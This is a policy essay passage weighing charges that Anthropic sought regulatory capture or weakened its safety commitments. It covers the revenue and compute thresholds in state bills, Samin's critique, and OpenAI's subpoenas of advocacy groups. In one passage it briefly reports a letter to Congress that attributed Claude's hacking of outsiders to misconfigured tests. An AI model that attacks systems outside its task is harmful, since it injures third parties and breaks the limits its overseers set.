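| Measure | Anthropic's position | Developers covered |
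|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Accepted the cost threshold; never formally supported the bill | More than 10^26 calculations and $100 million in training costs |
| Transparency proposal, July 2025 | Its own | Roughly $100 million or more in annual revenue |
| SB 53, 2025 | Endorsed | More than 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue, for the strictest duties |
| Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 | Its own | More than 10^25 calculations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending |

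These thresholds count heavily against the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups. Anthropic's 2024 revenue of $386 million would have put it below SB 53's revenue threshold, although it was already one of the leading developers. A newcomer could therefore reach the frontier before the strictest duties applied. This also creates a safety problem, because a company with no product to sell could train a very dangerous model and still be exempt. The research-spending test in the 2026 framework partly addresses this problem.

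Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes the charge more carefully, arguing that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can absorb more easily than small ones. If compliance cost every covered company $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales and about 0.015% for Anthropic, at the $65 billion annual rate it had reached by August 2026. The burden on the smallest covered company would be about 130 times heavier as a share of revenue. Even so, $10 million would seldom keep a company out of a market where training a model can cost far more.

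Townhall also says that Anthropic would clear a threshold based on model size while start-ups would not. This gets the thresholds backwards, since only companies above them have to comply. Its claim that Anthropic prefers audits to liability, which would cost the company more, also fits the record poorly. Anthropic built its 2024 proposal around liability and later opposed an Illinois bill that would have shielded it from liability.

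The thresholds are a weaker defense when it comes to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Many small companies build products on models that large companies such as Meta give away. If regulation made Meta stop, those companies would lose a cheap alternative to Claude even though they were exempt themselves. SB 53 doesn't forbid open releases, but a power to block dangerous models would affect them more, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. According to Kahn, Amodei said in August 2026 that he wanted rules that allowed open models while addressing their particular risks.

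In the same post, Amodei said that Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slowed leading companies and helped smaller ones. Sacks replied that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks thought it too powerful to centralise. Kahn sided with Amodei and compared AI to restaurants. He argued that chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small owners do, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

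Sacks objected on different grounds in September 2026, when Amodei proposed that companies agree to slow down. Sacks accused him of wanting to suspend antitrust law to "form a cartel". *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) similarly argues that Anthropic needs the industry to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. An agreement among market leaders to limit what they produce deserves suspicion. But slowing only the leaders would help the companies behind them catch up, so the agreement would protect Anthropic's position only if it also bound those companies.

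Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* that the company's share price soared on 30 November, the day Amodei shared his next essay asking for federal rules. Investors may have thought regulation would help the company, expected Congress to ignore Amodei, or had other reasons to buy. Terry (2026) described a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

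### Samin's case against Anthropic

Mikhail Samin, who works on AI governance, thinks Anthropic has asked for too little. He believes that managing the risks of future AI will require the capacity to regulate it globally. In November 2025 he published a long argument that Anthropic's leaders were untrustworthy. He urged Anthropic's employees to demand stronger governance and to consider stopping work on more capable models.

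Some of his claims rest on public documents, and others on people he does not name.

| Samin's claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic quietly dropped a 2023 commitment to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause training | Successive versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| It dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger before training models at the level below | The same policy; Anthropic acknowledged the change in a later version |
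| It loosened its security standard for insider theft a week before releasing the first model that triggered the standard | The same policy, May 2025 |
| It had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed | A co-founder's public reply, and a former employee's confirmation |
| Amodei told early investors that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities | Investors' recollections, one of them public; no written promise |
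| Clark misrepresented New York's RAISE Act | Clark's public post and the text of the bill |
| Anthropic opposed mandatory safety policies in private meetings in Europe | Unnamed sources |
| Clark pressed Representative Jay Obernolte to preempt state AI laws in December 2024 | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic tried to kill SB 1047 | Letters show that it sought to weaken the bill; the rest depends largely on unnamed sources |

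The documentary evidence is strongest on Anthropic's promises about its own conduct. The commitment to budget for a pause matters most, because a company without money set aside will find a pause much harder to accept. Three months after Samin's post, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

Clark had warned that RAISE's large fines for technical violations were "a real risk to smaller companies". At that stage, the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. A company can spend that much and still be far smaller than Google, but few people would call it small. Clark's complaint also fits poorly with Sacks's criticism of Anthropic, since Anthropic was objecting to a safety bill on behalf of smaller competitors.

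Even if true, the claim about Obernolte would reveal less than it seems to. Amodei has long preferred a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, so the claim's importance depends on whether Clark wanted Congress to replace the state laws with strong rules or with nothing. Samin's unnamed source does not say which.

Samin also argued that the direction of Anthropic's changes suggests something other than evidence was responsible. If its leaders were simply learning from new evidence, he wrote, their views should move like a random walk, sometimes towards more caution and sometimes towards less. A person who can predict which way the next piece of evidence will push him should already have moved that way. In Samin's account, Anthropic instead kept moving towards OpenAI's positions.

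This is a good argument, although one lasting cause, such as faster competition, can also push an honest person in the same direction several times. Later events support only half of it. In 2026 Anthropic weakened its promises about its own behaviour, as Samin would have expected, but it publicly asked for stricter laws than it had before.

### Replies from staff and others

An Anthropic alignment researcher answered Samin publicly. He accepted some of the underlying facts but rejected much of the framing, and said he had non-public information that supported very different conclusions. Samin had claimed that Anthropic worked hard to weaken SB 1047, tried to kill it, and behaved better than its rivals only because of pressure from staff. The researcher called the first claim complicated and the other two false. In his view, Anthropic had tried to weaken a strong bill enough that it could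 pass.

His testimony deserves some weight because he had written down in advance what would make him resign. But outsiders can't examine his private information, just as they can't question Samin's unnamed sources.

A second commenter, who disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, thought Samin's term "untrustworthy" was too vague without a comparison to other AI companies or to companies in general. He advised people to use the post as a collection of links. Samin answered that a conclusion can be simple and still be true. He also removed a quotation attributed to an Anthropic employee after learning that it was somebody else's recollection of a conversation.

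Other people looked for a middle position. One suggested that Anthropic's leaders might sincerely pursue their mission but hold biased beliefs about how to do it, and might report events selectively without feeling that they were deceiving anyone. Commercial capture would look much like this from inside, and it requires no conspiracy. Another thought the deeper disagreement was about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a compromise is sensible or unforgivable, depending on how great they think the danger is.

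Nathan Calvin of Encode updated the critics' case in autumn 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin's list included Anthropic's enormous spending on computing power and a letter to Congress, later partly withdrawn, that attributed Claude's hacking of outsiders to misconfigured tests. It also included a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the draft was better than passing nothing, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's insistence that only a rigorous federal law could justify blocking the states.

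Amodei replied with his own list, which included SB 53, the delayed release of Claude Mythos, strict filtering of biology questions, the refusal of the Pentagon's terms and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He added that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for any of these. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a great deal, but thought other considerations had left it little choice in several cases. The two lists can't settle the dispute, because each man chose his own examples and a company can make large sacrifices for one principle while abandoning another.

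### The case against OpenAI

Samin wrote that other AI companies had behaved much worse than Anthropic over SB 1047. Former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders in their 2024 letter on the bill, have made a similar complaint about trust. OpenAI also had agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising it. OpenAI withdrew them after they became public in May 2024, two months before Anthropic's agreements became known.

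Samin links Sam Altman's change of position on licensing to the OpenAI board's loss of power. When Altman asked for a federal agency in May 2023, he answered to a non-profit board that cared about safety and could dismiss him. The board tried to dismiss him that November and failed, after which he may have had less reason to ask for regulation. The dates fit, but Samin has no document that connects the two events, and Altman could have pleased the board with a much milder request.

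The most serious accusation from watchdog groups concerns subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) that OpenAI sent in 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, to groups that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that a sheriff's deputy served one on Calvin at his home. Calvin says OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB 53 with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

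OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of the existing case against Musk and meant to preserve evidence, according to The Decoder. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* quotes Calvin's reply that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. He thought OpenAI was using an unrelated lawsuit to intimidate supporters of a bill "while the bill was still being debated".

OpenAI's question about whether Musk paid for Encode's campaign was clearly relevant to the lawsuit, but its request for messages about SB 53 was much less so. Lawyers often request more than they need, so this does not prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, but a small organisation might hesitate to support the next bill. OpenAI does not deny sending the subpoenas, so that part of the critics' case does not depend on anonymous sources.

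### The defence from influence

Anthropic's usual defence is that a company has to be near the front to make AI safer, which is also the reason its founders gave for building AI at all. Calvin's list quotes a blunter version from Anthropic in 2026, "you can't do safety from second place". A leading developer can also expect legislators to listen. Some outsiders agree with Anthropic. One commenter thought many of its employees trusted their leaders too much, but still thought it was probably good that the company had advanced the frontier.

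The argument is older than Anthropic. According to Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei urged the company in 2019 to scale up its language models as fast as possible but hold back their release. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when academic laboratories considered ten chips a luxury. OpenAI took the lead, and other companies raced to catch up. Samin concludes that Anthropic's founders started the race they now warn about. The founders could answer that somebody else would soon have discovered the benefits of scale.

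Similarly, officials are more likely to consult a company that praises what it can in their policies, as Amodei did in October 2025. Employees, too, can do more to change a company from inside than after resigning. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, an essay critical of the company, objects that this reasoning led the safety community to keep supporting Anthropic as it moved from cautious research to selling models to Amazon and the military. Engineers kept applying for jobs there, so the company suffered little from the change.

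The main problem with the defence is that it can excuse any concession, since each one seems small compared with the influence it preserves. A company that reasons this way may never use its influence, because doing so always risks losing it.

To avoid this, a company has to say beforehand what it will not give up. Anthropic did so twice. It kept its two limits on military use at considerable risk, but it dropped its promise to pause when keeping it might have let competitors get ahead. Some critics have also asked Anthropic to publish an estimate comparing the risk it creates with the risk it prevents. Without one, nobody can tell whether a concession was worth making.

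Defenders also argue that a weak law that passes is better than a strong one that fails. They have some evidence, since SB 1047 failed, while SB 53 passed and New York and Illinois followed. Suppose a strong bill would do 10 units of good and has a 20% chance of becoming law, while a weak one would do 3 units and has a 90% chance. The weak bill has the higher expected value, 2.7 units against 2.

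But a leading developer's support affects those chances. If it would raise the strong bill's chance to 30%, that bill's expected value would rise to 3, making it the better choice. When a company withholds its support and then points out that the bill could not pass, the bill's poor chances are partly the result of the company's own decision. Nobody knows how much a clear endorsement of SB 1047 would have mattered to Governor Newsom.

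### Too much regulation and too little

Sacks and Samin cannot both be right about how much regulation Anthropic wants overall. When Sacks made his accusation in October 2025, Anthropic was asking mainly for disclosure. A month later, Samin complained that it had retreated to asking for disclosure. Samin's complaint fits Anthropic's requests in 2024 and 2025, while Sacks's description better fits its requests in 2026.

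Safety advocates and competitors could still both be right in a narrower sense, because a lenient rule can still put a company's rivals at a disadvantage. A company might support duties that it already performs and its rivals do not, and oppose any that would change its own plans. Safety advocates would then find the rules too weak, and competitors would find them a burden. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, accuses Anthropic of both rigging the rules against its rivals and weakening its own safety commitments while warning of catastrophe.

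The combined charge can be tested against rules that would burden Anthropic at least as much as its competitors. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. This would hurt whichever company was ahead, and Anthropic was one of the leaders. Anthropic's draft bill fits the charge better, since it would have removed some state rules and made it very difficult for the government to block a model.

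Sacks and Samin also both distrust companies that help write or enforce their own rules. Sacks doubts that METR, which Amodei suggested as an outside evaluator, is independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. Samin doubts that Anthropic's board and trust could restrain its leaders. But Sacks fears a powerful regulator, while Samin wants one with enough expertise and authority to overrule the companies.
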